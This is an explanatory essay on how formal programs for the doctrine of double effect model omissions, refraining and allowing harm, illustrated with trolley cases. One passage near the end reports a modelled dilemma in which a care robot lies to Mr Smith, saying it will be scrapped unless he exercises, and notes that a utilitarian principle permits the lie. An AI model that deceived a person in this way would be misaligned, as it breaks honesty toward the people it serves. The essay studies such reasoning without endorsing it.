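# Omissions and allowing harm in formal models of double effect

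## Double effect, doing and allowing, and the trolley example

The doctrine of double effect is a principle in moral philosophy about acts that have both a good and a bad effect. According to the doctrine, an agent may sometimes cause harm as an unintended side effect of pursuing a good end, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. Philosophers trace the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that people may kill an attacker in self-defence if they aim to stay alive and use no more force than necessary. Later Catholic writers developed the idea into a list of conditions. In the 2010s, computer scientists began writing programs that use these conditions to check whether an action is permissible.

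The list covers acts, but an agent can also stand by while harm occurs. Anyone who writes such a program has to decide whether to model standing by as an event that fails to occur, an option without consequences, an empty action, or nothing at all. The program's verdict on doing nothing can depend on that decision.

### The four conditions

A standard wording comes from Joseph Mangan, writing in 1949, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes. A person who foresees that an action will have a good effect and a bad effect may perform it if four things are true together:

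1. Nature of the act: the action in itself is good or at least indifferent.
2. Intention: the agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. Means and end: the bad effect is not what produces the good effect.
4. Proportionality: the agent has a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

The *New Catholic Encyclopedia* adds that an agent who could get the good effect without the bad one should do so. Some philosophers make this a separate condition, a duty to look for less harmful alternatives. Mangan's conditions apply to one action at a time, but a duty to minimise harm requires a list of the other things the agent could do, so it matters whether that list includes doing nothing.

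Programmers have mostly reduced proportionality to a sum of good and bad effects. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, require that the net utility of an action, summed up to some time horizon, exceed a fixed positive number. Dennis (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, likewise requires a positive net balance of consequences. One survey, *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), classifies the doctrine as consequentialist, although its traditional form rules out some acts whatever their results. The older notion of a "grave reason" also covered more than a sum. The Stanford entry reports a Catholic tradition of weighing, among other things, how certain the bad effect is and how far it depends on the act.

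Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state their conditions for an action that an agent carries out at a given time. Dennis instead includes inaction among the options of a smart home, which can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither.

### Two distinctions that cross

The doctrine relies on a distinction between harm that an agent intends and harm that the agent merely foresees. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) counts an outcome as intended if the agent aims at it as an end or as a means. Any other outcome that the agent knows will follow is merely foreseen.

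The doing/allowing distinction is a different line. It is the claim that bringing harm about is harder to justify than letting the same harm happen. In the sense of allowing that concerns Foot, a sequence of events is already in train, and the agent could intervene but does not. (Foot sets aside a second sense, in which someone removes an obstacle, as when a person pulls a plug and allows water to flow.) People often run the two lines together, equating what we do with what we intend and what we allow with what we foresee. Foot's own cases show that they cross:

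| | The agent intends the harm | The agent only foresees the harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Doing** | A judge has an innocent man executed to pacify rioters who would otherwise kill five hostages. | The driver of a runaway tram steers away from five workers and onto a track where the tram kills one. |
| **Allowing** | Someone withholds food from a starving beggar because researchers need a body. | Doctors give a scarce drug to five patients, and a sixth, who needed the whole supply, dies. |

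Comparing the judge with the doctors changes both factors at once, so we learn little about either. The Stanford entry lists that kind of comparison among the common misreadings of double effect. Colombo (2018), in *The Doing/Allowing Distinction*, gives a pair of cases with the same intention. A doctor who injects a lethal drug and a doctor who unplugs a life-sustaining machine may both intend the patient's death to end pain, yet most people describe only the injection as killing. Colombo also suggests that the two distinctions are easy to confuse because, in familiar cases, judgements about both draw on the same expectations about what normally happens.

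Foot then asked which of these distinctions explains our verdicts, and answered in terms of duties. A negative duty is a duty not to injure, and a positive duty, in Foot's broad use, is a duty to bring aid. The tram driver will injure someone on either track, so two negative duties conflict and the driver should do the least injury. The doctors face a conflict between positive duties and may help the greater number. The judge can bring aid only by injuring someone, and may not do so because the duty not to injure is generally stricter than the duty to bring aid.

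So far double effect gives the same answers. Foot then imagines a hospital that could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom nobody can move. The sixth patient's death would be purely a side effect, and the numbers are the same as in the scarce drug case, but Foot thinks making the gas is plainly worse than withholding the drug. Foot concludes that intention has a "quite subsidiary role" in such judgements and that the difference between avoiding injury and bringing aid mostly explains them.

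A defender of double effect could reply that the gas fails on proportionality, because the sixth death depends wholly on the hospital's act, whereas the patient who goes without the drug dies of an illness. That seems a fair reading of the older tradition, but it brings the doing/allowing distinction into the fourth condition, so the defender concedes a good part of Foot's point. Foot's account has a weakness too, because intention helps determine which duty is at stake. Letting the beggar die looks like a failure to aid, but Foot is inclined to class it as a breach of negative duty because the onlooker aims at the death.

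Philosophers dispute whether the doing/allowing distinction matters morally at all. James Rachels compared Smith, who drowns a young cousin in the bath, with Jones, who comes intending to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Jones seems no better than Smith, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, report Warren Quinn's answer that the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify a harm. An unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die can be equally bad even if killing needs much stronger reasons to justify it. Quinn's version is the relevant one for a program that issues permissions, since such a program determines what is justified and does not assess blame.

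### The running example

A train is heading toward five people who cannot get clear. An agent standing next to a switch can divert the train onto a side track, where it will kill one person. If the agent does nothing, the train will kill the five. *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) introduced this version, which replaces Foot's driver with a bystander.

In Thomson's footbridge variant, there is no switch, and the agent stands on a bridge over the track beside a very heavy man. If the agent pushes the man off, the train kills him, but his body stops it and saves the five.

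On the usual analysis, throwing the switch meets all four conditions. Moving a lever is morally indifferent in itself, the agent intends the rescue, and five lives outweigh one. Thomson tests the means condition by imagining that the one person had vanished just before the agent acted. The agent at the switch could still save the five, but the agent on the bridge could not, so only the push uses a death as a means. Thomson did not think the test captured everything. If the side track loops back toward the five, so that only the body of the one stops the train, throwing the switch also fails the test, but Thomson still thought the agent was permitted to throw it.

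The usual verdict on the original switch case, that a bystander may turn the trolley, is disputed. Thomson gave it up in 2008 and argued that a bystander may not turn the trolley on a stranger. Frances Kamm, who keeps the doing/allowing distinction, considers a version with five people on each track. If killing and letting die were morally equivalent, the agent could either throw the switch or leave it, but it seems clear that the agent must leave it.

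Thomson holds that a driver who sits still kills the five, while a bystander who stands still only lets them die. She draws this distinction even though the two can be equally motionless, observing that for the driver, driving into the five would consist in "just sitting there, doing nothing".

The result of applying the four conditions to the bystander's standing still depends on whether it counts as an act. If it does, its good effect is one survival and its bad effect is five deaths. The act is indifferent in itself, the agent need not intend the deaths, and the deaths are not what keeps the one person alive, but it fails on proportionality because five people die and only one survives. If standing still is not an act, the conditions don't apply and no verdict follows. In choosing between these results, whoever builds the model also takes a position on doing and allowing, perhaps without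 noticing.

### Five terms for not acting

An *omission* occurs when an agent does not perform a specific action that they could have performed. An agent who could throw the switch but spends the last seconds shouting a warning omits to throw it, even though they are doing something else. An agent locked in a hut, out of reach of the switch, does not omit to throw it, because they could not have done so.

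*Refraining* is an omission that the agent chooses. Someone who is looking at a phone and never sees the train omits to throw the switch but does not refrain from throwing it.

*Letting happen*, or allowing, is a relation between an agent and an outcome. If the agent refrains from throwing the switch and the train's brakes then catch, the agent has let nobody die. Some harmful omissions are not cases of allowing either. In Foot's example, an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance rather than allowing it to be spoiled. An agent can also seem to allow a death by acting, as when a benefactor phones an attorney to cancel a payment and a starving child dies as a result. Woollard and colleagues note that philosophers disagree about such cases.

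A *null action* is the element of a model that stands for doing nothing. A bystander who shouts, one with a phone and one who coolly watches act and choose differently, but a model whose only options are "throw" and the null action "wait" represents all three as waiting. If the modeller leaves out the null action, the model has no element that represents what any of them does.

The *default action* is the conduct with which one compares an agent's actual conduct to decide what the agent caused or whom they harmed. For a passer-by, the obvious default is to leave the switch alone, which is also the null action. But suppose the agent is a signaller with standing orders to send every train onto the side track. Relative to that default, the signaller causes five deaths by doing nothing and changes nothing by throwing the switch. In Colombo's account, the default depends on what people expect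 as natural, standard or morally required, so two observers may set it differently.

The signaller's orders do not change the *default trajectory*, which is the course events take if the agent does not intervene. With or without orders, the train stays on the main track and the five die.

### Three notations

The *event calculus* is a logic for working out what is true at a time from a record of what has happened. Its basic items are events and *fluents*, which are properties that can change over time, such as "the train is on the main track". Shanahan, in *The Event Calculus Explained*, gives this central rule:

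$$\text{HoldsAt}(f,t_2) \leftarrow \text{Happens}(a,t_1) \wedge \text{Initiates}(a,f,t_1) \wedge t_1 < t_2 \wedge \neg\text{Clipped}(t_1,f,t_2)$$

In words, fluent *f* holds at time *t*₂ if an earlier event *a* started it and no event has ended ("clipped") it in between. The second condition expresses *inertia*, the principle that a property persists until something ends it. Shanahan adds a default assumption that no events occur beyond those in the record. If the record contains no throw, no throw occurs and the train stays where it was, so an omission needs no formula of its own. A null action can still have a formula, as with the sneeze in Shanahan's example of a man with a gun. The sneeze occurs at a definite time but has no effects, so the gun stays loaded.

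A *logic program* consists of rules with a conclusion on the left and conditions on the right:

$$\text{die(five)} \leftarrow \text{on\_main(five)},\ \textit{not}\ \text{diverted}$$

The five die if they are on the main track and nothing in the program proves that the train has been diverted. This is *negation as failure*, in which "not *c*" succeeds when *c* cannot be proved. Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner's tutorial *Answer Set Programming*, first published in 2009, gives the example of a man who counts as single because nothing in the program proves that he is a husband. The tutorial also covers pairs of rules that each depend on the failure of the other. For example, a program with the rules "throw if not wait" and "wait if not throw" has two *stable models*. A stable model is a set of facts that matches exactly what the rules derive when that set is used to decide which "not" conditions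 succeed. The two models conveniently represent the agent's choice, since the agent throws in one and waits in the other.

A *structural causal model* uses variables and equations in place of rules. Let *S* be 1 if the agent throws the switch and 0 if not, let *T* be 1 if the train takes the side track, and let *F* be 1 if the five die:

$$T = S, \qquad F = 1 - T$$

An *intervention* replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains. To model a jammed switch, the modeller replaces *T* = *S* with *T* = 0, and the five now die even if the agent throws the switch. To find what the agent's conduct contributed, the modeller sets *S* to 1, then to 0, and compares the results. Throwing and not throwing are both values of *S*, with equal standing. A modeller could let *S* = 1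 mean "leaves the switch alone", rewrite the first equation as *T* = 1 − *S*, and get the same answer to every question about the train and the five. The equations don't mark either value as inactivity or as the default, so the modeller has to add that information.

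## Omissions in event calculi and logic programs

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, applied double effect to the trolley problem in a simplified event calculus. Their program combines the switch and footbridge cases. The train starts on section 0 of the main track, and five people are on section 4. One person is on section 3 of the side track and another is on the bridge. At step 0 the agent either throws the switch or pushes the person off the bridge. Everything after that happens through *automatic events*, which occur without the agent's choice as soon as their preconditions hold. A "run" moves the train one section per step, and a "crash" kills whoever is on the section the train has reached.

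The conditions of double effect become rules that derive "impermissible". One of the rules for the means condition is:

$$\text{Impermissible}(a,t) \leftarrow \text{Occurs}(a,t),\ \text{Consequence}(a,e_1),\ \text{Prevents}(e_1,e_2),\ \text{Undesirable}(e_1),\ \text{Undesirable}(e_2)$$

It forbids an action that leads to one bad event which in turn prevents another. The push fits this description, because the crash into the person from the bridge prevents the crash into the five. The proportionality rule starts with Occurs(*a*, *t*) as well, so it also applies only to an action that the agent performs. (The rule for the nature of the act lacks that condition, but it too is a rule about actions.)

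### Standing by as a missing option

The agent's options come from a choice rule:

$$1\,\{\text{Occurs}(\text{push},0),\ \text{Occurs}(\text{switch},0)\}\,1$$

The numbers are the minimum and maximum number of actions the agent may pick, so the agent picks exactly one. The solver builds one candidate model with a push and one with a throw, but none in which the agent does neither. A further rule deletes any candidate that contains an impermissible action. This leaves only the throw, which is the usual verdict.

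The gap appears when both actions are impermissible. Berreby and colleagues report that swapping the numbers of people on the two tracks makes throwing the switch impermissible. The push is still impermissible because it uses a death as a means. That leaves no stable model, even though the agent should obviously do nothing.

If we change the first 1 in the choice rule to 0, the solver builds a third candidate, in which the agent does nothing and the train hits the five at step 4. No action has occurred, so no rule derives "impermissible", and the candidate survives. With the original numbers, the program then permits both throwing the switch and standing by. With the numbers swapped, it permits only standing by. That answer is right, but the program reaches it without testing standing by against the conditions of double effect. The solver keeps any candidate that no rule eliminates, so the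 program would also permit standing by if there were five thousand people on the main track and nobody on the side track.

In *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) rebuilt the program as separate modules for what happens, what causes what, which events are good and which acts are right. The rules in the last module apply only to what the modeller has declared as an act, so anything else is neither permissible nor impermissible in the model.

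Their test case is a doctor with three experimental treatments for a serious disease. Out of 100 patients, Alpha cures 15 and kills 20, Beta cures 30 and kills 25, and Gamma cures 50 and kills 30, but 30 of Gamma's cures depend on organs from the patients it killed. When the doctor values helpfulness, double effect permits only Beta. The doctor cannot withhold treatment, because the modellers did not declare that as an action.

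Adding a declared act of giving nothing would not change what double effect implies about the three treatments, since the doctrine assesses each act separately. It would matter for principles that compare acts, such as act utilitarianism. In a second run, Berreby and colleagues define the good as respect for the right to life, so each patient left unchanged by a treatment counts as a good outcome. Alpha then scores 15 + 65 − 20 = 60, the highest of the three, and act utilitarianism permits only Alpha. Giving nothing would leave all 100 patients unchanged and score 100, so act utilitarianism would forbid every treatment.

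### Omissions as events

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018), in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, added omissions to the event calculus because they consider people to blame for choosing not to rescue a drowning child. Their new choice rule lets an agent perform at most one action at each step. They treat an omission as an event, but tie each omission to one action to avoid mysterious "negative events". An agent who does nothing therefore commits one omission for each action available.

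The first rule settles when an omission occurs. (All the rules here leave out an index for the simulation.)

$$\text{complete}(\text{omit}(d,x),t) \leftarrow \text{complete}(\text{act}(d,x),t),\ \textit{not}\ \text{performs}(\text{act}(d,x),t),\ \textit{not}\ \text{overtaken}(\text{act}(d,x),t)$$

Here *d* is an agent and *x* is something the agent could do. An action is "complete" when its preconditions hold, and "overtaken" when an event with higher priority displaces it. An agent locked in a hut does not omit to throw the switch if the modeller has listed being within reach of it as a precondition. The rule doesn't separate omitting from refraining. Berreby and colleagues call actions and omissions "volitions" and describe a volition as a decision made, but the rule checks only that the agent did not perform the action. It therefore assigns the same omission to a bystander who never looks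 up from a phone and to one who watches and decides not to act.

The next two rules give an omission the opposite effects of its action:

$$\text{effect}(\text{omit}(d,x),f) \leftarrow \text{effect}(\text{act}(d,x),\text{neg}(f))$$

$$\text{effect}(\text{omit}(d,x),\text{neg}(f)) \leftarrow \text{effect}(\text{act}(d,x),f)$$

In the paper's example, turning off a light ends the fluent "the light is on" and starts "the light is off". Omitting to turn it off therefore starts "the light is on" and ends "the light is off". The light was already on, so nothing in the room changes, but the program now contains an event that can count as a cause of the light being on.

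Without a further restriction, a person sitting in a lit room would at every step omit to turn off the light. So an action is complete at time *t* only if the agent did not omit it at *t* − 1. This prevents the same omission at two consecutive steps, but not at alternate ones. If the person leaves the light on throughout, omissions occur at steps 1 and 3 but not at step 2. Finer time steps would still increase the number of omissions. The restriction also has the odd consequence that someone who omits to turn off the light at step 1 is unable to turn it off at step 2.

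### Causing, enabling, preventing and excluding

Once omissions count as events, they can start a causal chain. The 2018 model classifies causal relations by whether the later event occurs or fails to occur, and by whether it is automatic or depends on an agent's choice.

| | The later event is automatic | The later event is an action or omission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **It comes about** | *Causes*: throwing the switch causes the crash on the side track. | *Enables*: unlocking the switch hut enables a bystander to throw the switch. |
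| **It fails to come about** | *Prevents*: throwing the switch prevents the crash on the main track. | *Excludes*: locking the hut excludes the throw. |

The right-hand column exists because Berreby and colleagues think nobody can be fully causally responsible for another person's choice. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, John enables Pat's action and Pat causes the harm. An agent can also enable an omission. If a donor funds a charity that then fails to hand out medical supplies, the donor has enabled that failure but keeps the credit for donating, and the charity becomes more culpable. Anything that excludes an action also excludes the matching omission. For example, locking the hut means the bystander neither throws the switch nor omits to throw it.

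The label doesn't depend on how the chain began. An action, an omission and an automatic event can all cause a crash, in the same sense of "cause". The model is explicitly meant to be neutral on whether omissions differ morally from actions, and it records which kind of event started the chain, so a later ethical rule could treat them differently. But anyone who thinks that a bystander merely lets the five die has to add that view to a model in which the bystander's omission can cause the deaths.

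### The 2018 rules on the 2015 trolley

The 2018 paper illustrates its rules with a car wreck, but we can apply them to the trolley program by hand. To keep things simple, we will leave out the footbridge at first.

Throwing the switch requires the train to be on main section 0, ends "the train is on main 0" and starts "the train is on side 0". Under the opposite-effects rules, omitting to throw it starts "the train is on main 0" and ends "the train is on side 0". The agent does nothing at step 0, so the omission occurs. The automatic run also occurs at step 0 and carries the train to main 1. At step 1 the train is therefore both on main 1, because it has moved, and on main 0, because the agent omitted to divert it.

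So the fault is real, and two separate rules produce it. The train's position is a *non-inertial* fluent, meaning that it normally lapses after one step unless something renews it. The 2018 model has a special rule for such fluents:

$$\text{holds}(f,t+1) \leftarrow \text{occurs}(\text{omit}(d,x),t),\ \text{holds}(f,t),\ \text{nonInertial}(f)$$

An omission keeps every non-inertial fluent true for one more step, so even without the opposite effects the train would still be on main 0 at step 1. The 2015 program already had a mild form of this problem. In its published trace for the thrown switch, the train is on both main 1 and side 0 at step 1, because the run and the throw take effect together. Another event then takes priority over the next run on the main track, and the train's extra position disappears.

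The 2015 paper allows at most one automatic event per step. At step 1 the train could run from main 0 or from main 1, so the modeller must rank the two runs, and the ranking matters a great deal.

| Step | No omission rules | Omission rules, run from main 0 first | Omission rules, run from main 1 first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | main 0 | main 0 | main 0 |
| 1 | main 1 | main 0 and main 1 | main 0 and main 1 |
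| 2 | main 2 | main 1 | main 2 |
| 3 | main 3 | main 2 | main 3 |
| 4 | main 4, crash | main 3 | main 4, crash |
| 5 | | main 4, crash | |
| Does the omission cause the crash? | The model has no omission | Yes | No |

The omission can contribute to the deaths of the five only through the fluent it starts, "the train is on main 0" at step 1. If the train continues from main 0, a causal chain links the omission to the crash. If it continues from main 1 instead, the chain ends with that fluent, and the omission does not contribute to the deaths.

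The 2015 proportionality rules can be extended from actions to omissions. Under either ranking, not throwing the switch prevents the crash on the side track, because it ends "the train is on side 0". Under the first ranking it also causes five deaths, which outweigh the one death prevented, so it is impermissible. Under the second ranking it only prevents a death, so it is permissible. The five die under both rankings, but the moral verdict changes with a technical choice about which of two phantom trains moves first.

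Putting the footbridge back makes things worse. If the agent throws the switch at step 0, the agent also omits to push anyone, and that omission keeps "the train is on main 0" true at step 1, although throwing the switch should have made it false.

*Cadre déclaratif modulaire de raisonnement éthique*, a French journal article from 2018, has a tidier trolley program, in which a run explicitly ends the train's old position and any action by the agent takes priority over a run. The article simulates only the push and the throw, but it mentions the omission model as an extension of its own model, so it is fair to combine the two. Under the 2018 rules, an omission inherits the priority of its action, so omitting to throw the switch blocks the first run and holds the train on main 0 for a step. The train is now in one place at a time, and the omission does cause the crash, but the crash happens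 at step 4 instead of step 3. If the push is also available, the agent omits to push at steps 0, 2 and 4. Each omission holds the train back for a step, which halves its speed and moves the crash to step 6.

### Why the light works and the train doesn't

Berreby and colleagues describe an omission as having no effect on the current state of the world, and conclude that whatever was true before it stays true after it. This holds for a light, which stays on if nobody touches it, but not for a moving train, whose default trajectory is a series of changes that continues if nobody diverts it. The rules encode the claim that nothing changes when an agent omits to act, which is different from the claim that the agent changes nothing.

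The authors say that the opposite effects of an omission are causal and not "operational", meaning that they should explain the state of the world without altering it. However, the program stores causal and operational effects under the same predicate, *effect*, and the rule that updates the fluents uses all of them. Even the light example fails when a second person is in the room. If Ann turns the light off while Bob does not, Bob's omission starts the fluent "the light is on", and the light stays on unless the modeller has given Ann's action priority. The 2015 program would not have this problem, since it has no omissions.

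An obvious repair is to let omissions appear in causal chains but not change fluents. This works for the light, but in the 2015 trolley case it removes the causal link along with the phantom train, because "the train is on main 0" is then false at step 1 and the omission has nothing left to cause. To recover the link, the modeller would have to compare the whole course of events with and without the throw. The 2018 paper has counterfactual tests of that kind, but uses them only on pairs of events that the event rules have already linked.

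The opposite-effects rules can also make an omission fail the first condition of double effect. In the 2015 program, an event is undesirable in itself if it directly ends a fluent that counts as a right. Suppose treating a patient directly starts the fluent "the patient is safe", and the modeller counts safety as a right. Not treating the patient then directly ends that fluent, so the omission is bad in itself and no good effect can justify it. Foot's doctors, who give a scarce drug to five patients and have none left for the sixth, would be doing something intrinsically wrong by not treating the sixth.

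In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) find the same mistake in programs that make the five deaths a direct effect of "doing nothing" and the single death a direct effect of pulling the lever. Each option then in itself violates the right to life, and pulling the lever becomes much like shooting someone. They advise giving the two options direct effects only on the trolley's movement and using a causal definition to connect that movement to the deaths. This seems right, but the verdict on standing by then depends entirely on how well the model handles movement.

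### Watching as something the agent does

An older approach avoids the problem by giving inaction a rule of its own. Pereira and Saptawijaya (2007), in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, wrote programs that look ahead. The program assumes each available decision in turn, derives its consequences and then chooses among the results. A decision that it may assume in this way is an *abducible*. In the bystander case there are two, "throwing_switch" and "watching", and the rules for watching are short:

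$$\text{train\_straight} \leftarrow \text{consider(watching)}$$

$$\text{end(die(5))} \leftarrow \text{train\_straight}$$

The paper calls watching "an omission of action", but formally it is a positive choice, just as throwing the switch is. In this report's terms, watching is a null action with harmful consequences.

The program applies double effect in two stages. First, it discards any decision whose outcome is labelled "i_kill", for intentional killing. The outcome of shoving the man off the footbridge has that label, while the outcome of throwing the switch is labelled "ni_kill". Watching leads to "die(5)", which has neither label, so the first stage can never discard it. Rachels's Jones, who comes to kill his cousin and then watches him drown, would also pass this stage.

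The second stage compares the number of deaths. A companion paper, *Moral Decision Making with ACORDA* (Pereira and Saptawijaya, 2007), uses two rules for this. If *N* people die when the agent watches and *K* die when the agent throws the switch, the program eliminates watching when *N* > *K* and throwing the switch when *N* ≤ *K*, so a tie always results in inaction.

For the ordinary bystander, then, the program classifies watching as permissible at the first stage but ranks it below another decision at the second. This is a milder verdict than "impermissible". On the footbridge, where the only alternative is to shove the man, watching is the only permissible decision.

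Berreby and colleagues criticised this program in 2015 because the modeller labels by hand which killings are intentional, and the program cannot derive this from the causal facts. The criticism is fair, and it also applies to watching, since the first rule sends the train straight on whenever this bystander watches, even if someone else has thrown the switch. However, the older program could represent a bystander who does nothing, and their replacement could not.

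### Omission as negation

A logic can also represent an omission without any event or option. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson 2026) presents FULL (Formula of the Universal Law Logic), which formalises Kant's test that people should act only on a principle they could consistently will everyone to follow. FULL's treatment of omissions makes a useful contrast, though it is not a version of double effect.

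If Does(*a*, *b*) means that agent *a* performs action *b*, the omission is ¬Does(*a*, *b*). The agent need not have been able to perform the action, so a person locked in a hut "omits" to throw the switch just as the bystander does. FULL's omissions therefore include every case of not doing something, which makes them broader than omissions in the sense used here.

A negated statement can also be a cause. Olson accepts that the causal status of omissions is a matter of debate, but argues that failing to help a drowning child clearly matters morally. A modeller could write:

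$$\text{Causes}(\neg\text{Does}(\text{agent},\text{throw}),\ \text{die(five)})$$

FULL's only general rule about what causation implies is that if one thing causes another and the first is true, the second is true too. Given a causal law that not throwing the switch causes the five to die, they die if the agent doesn't throw it. FULL doesn't model the train's movement, so no phantom train can appear, but the causal law comes from the modeller rather than from a model of the tracks.

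A second bystander again causes a problem if we write the same law for both. If the first throws the switch and the second doesn't, the second bystander's law still implies that the five die, so the five survive only if both throw it. The modeller can avoid this by making each law conditional on nobody else's acting, and Olson attaches conditions to causal laws in other examples. But then the modeller has to foresee every other way the five might survive.

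FULL does allow a direct verdict on an omission, because it applies "permissible" and "impermissible" to a *maxim*, a piece of conduct together with its purpose. In Olson's example, Karli plans never to help anyone, so as to have time for leisure. The background facts are that everyone wants leisure and that nobody stays alive without some help from others. If everyone who wanted leisure helped nobody, Karli would get no help and would not be alive. But Karli must be alive to will anything, so the plan contradicts itself when everyone follows it. The plan is therefore impermissible, and Karli must help someone. Because the maxim includes a purpose that Karli wills, it is closer to refraining than a bare ¬Does statement is.

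The result is limited because it does not rule out declining to help a particular person. Suppose Jan is the only person Karli declines to help, again for the sake of leisure. Olson's procedure for universalising a maxim replaces a named person in the conduct with "some agent". The universal law is then that everyone who wants leisure leaves somebody unhelped. Everyone could still get help from somebody else, so on the same background facts no contradiction follows and the omission is permissible. This fits Kant's view that the duty to help is wide, leaving people free to choose when and whom to help. A bystander who leaves the switch alone on one occasion would pass the same test, however many people were on the main track.

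## Refraining as an option in structural causal models

Pereira and Saptawijaya give inaction its own name, "watching", while Olson writes it as the negation of an act. The software library HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents) supports both. Its model of the switch case includes a variable for refraining and the negation of the statement that the agent throws the switch. The two are true in exactly the same circumstances, but double effect treats them differently.

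*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes the HERA library, which checks an action against several ethical principles, including double effect. It also describes IMMANUEL, a robot that uses the library to explain moral judgements to people.

### Causal agency models

HERA represents a dilemma as a *causal agency model*. This is a structural causal model in which every variable is either true or false. It has six parts:

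- action variables, such as "throw the switch"
- consequence variables, such as "the five die"
- a structural equation for each consequence variable
- a set of intentions for each action
- a utility for each action and consequence
- a list of options, each of which makes exactly one action variable true

The equations must be acyclic, so the choice of option determines every consequence. The set of an action's intentions always includes the action itself, and every other member must be something the action causally influences.

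For causation, HERA uses a but-for test. In a model *M* where the agent has chosen option *w*, *y* is a but-for cause of φ under this condition:

$$y \leadsto \varphi \quad\text{if and only if}\quad M,w \models y \wedge \varphi \ \text{ and }\ M_{\{\neg y\}},w \models \neg\varphi$$

In words, *y* and φ are both true, but if we make *y* false and work through the equations again, φ becomes false. Here *y* is a *literal*, meaning a variable or the negation of one, so an absence can be a cause.

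Double effect permits an action if it meets five conditions:

1. The action's own utility is not negative.
2. The agent intends nothing with negative utility.
3. The agent intends something with positive utility.
4. No bad consequence is a but-for cause of a good one.
5. The utilities of the consequences that the action causes add up to more than zero.

### The switch case

Let *a*₁ be throwing the switch and *a*₂ refraining from throwing it. Let *c*₁ be the death of the one person on the side track and *c*₂ the deaths of the five. The equations are:

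$$c_1 := a_1, \qquad c_2 := \neg a_1$$

Each death counts −1 and each survival +1, so *c*₂ has utility −5 and ¬*c*₂ has utility +5. The actions themselves are neutral.

An agent who throws the switch intends ¬*c*₂, the survival of the five. The throw causes one death and five survivals, for a net utility of 4. The death, *c*₁, is not a means, because if we make *c*₁ false and leave the switch thrown, the five still live. The throw therefore meets all five conditions.

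Refraining is different because *a*₂ appears in neither equation. If the agent refrains and we then make *a*₂ false, *a*₁ is still false and the five still die, so *a*₂ causes nothing. Lindner and colleagues intended this and explain in a footnote that refraining "never directly causes harm, while it might let harm happen".

They also model two other dilemmas. In one, an overloaded boat will sink with everyone aboard unless the crew throws the biggest person into the sea, which saves the other three. In the other, a care robot tells the unmotivated Mr Smith that it will go to the junkyard unless he starts exercising. This is a lie, but it works, and he becomes healthy. The paper gives these verdicts:

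| Principle | Throw switch | Refrain | Throw man | Refrain | Lie | Refrain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Permitted | N/A | Permitted | N/A | Forbidden | N/A |
| Pareto | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |

The Pareto principle forbids an option only if another option is better in some respect and worse in none. Like the utilitarian principle, it compares the full outcomes of options, so it can be applied to refraining. HERA's definition of double effect depends on what an action causes, and refraining causes nothing.

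The paper is inconsistent about this, however. The table has "N/A" throughout, but the text calls refraining permissible in the switch and lying dilemmas. Taken literally, the five conditions give a third answer, that refraining is forbidden. Since *a*₂ influences nothing, an agent who refrains can intend only to refrain, so the third condition fails. Refraining also has no consequences to count, so the total utility is zero and the fifth condition fails too. But both conditions would fail in the same way for someone who left a switch alone on a deserted railway, so neither failure has anything to do with the people on the track. "Not applicable" therefore seems the most sensible of the three answers.

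The rule about intentions also means that nobody in such a model can refrain in order to bring something about. Rachels's Jones would have the same set of intentions as someone who stands by for any other reason, although the doctrine is supposed to distinguish between them.

### Judging refraining as "not throwing"

When the agent refrains, ¬*a*₁ is true. Making it false means making *a*₁ true, and then the five live and the one dies. By HERA's own definition, then, ¬*a*₁ is a but-for cause of the five deaths and of the one survival:

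$$u(c_2) + u(\neg c_1) = -5 + 1 = -4$$

If we judge refraining through ¬*a*₁ instead of *a*₂, it fails proportionality. (This takes a small extension of the definitions, because HERA's definition of a direct consequence mentions only unnegated variables. But the paper's own verdict on throwing the switch already needs the negated ¬*c*₂ as a consequence. Without it, the throw would score −1 and fail.)

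This failure, unlike the literal failure of *a*₂, depends on who is on the tracks. With one person on the main track and five on the side track, ¬*a*₁ scores −1 + 5 = 4 and satisfies the fifth condition.

When the numbers are equal, the model distinguishes doing from allowing only if refraining is represented as *a*₂ rather than ¬*a*₁. In *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, Lindner and Möllney put one person on each track. Throwing the switch then scores −1 + 1 = 0, which is not enough for double effect. Represented as ¬*a*₁, refraining also scores 0 and fails for the same reason. Represented as *a*₂, it causes nothing, so only throwing the switch fails because of a death. The model therefore gives Kamm's verdict, that the agent must leave the switch alone when there are five people on each track, only if it uses *a*₂ and "not applicable" is read as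 permission.

Lindner and Möllney apply a do-no-harm principle, which forbids any action that causes a bad consequence. It forbids pulling the lever and permits refraining. Their program generates an explanation that refraining is permitted because it does not cause the death of the person on the main track. This is true in the model only because the modellers left *a*₂ out of the equations, so a user who doubts that bystanders are innocent of such deaths would learn nothing from the explanation.

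Using ¬*a*₁ everywhere, though, would leave the care robot with no permissible option. Double effect forbids it to lie, because Mr Smith's false belief is the means to his health. Not lying would fail proportionality, because it causes him to stay unhealthy, which has utility −5.

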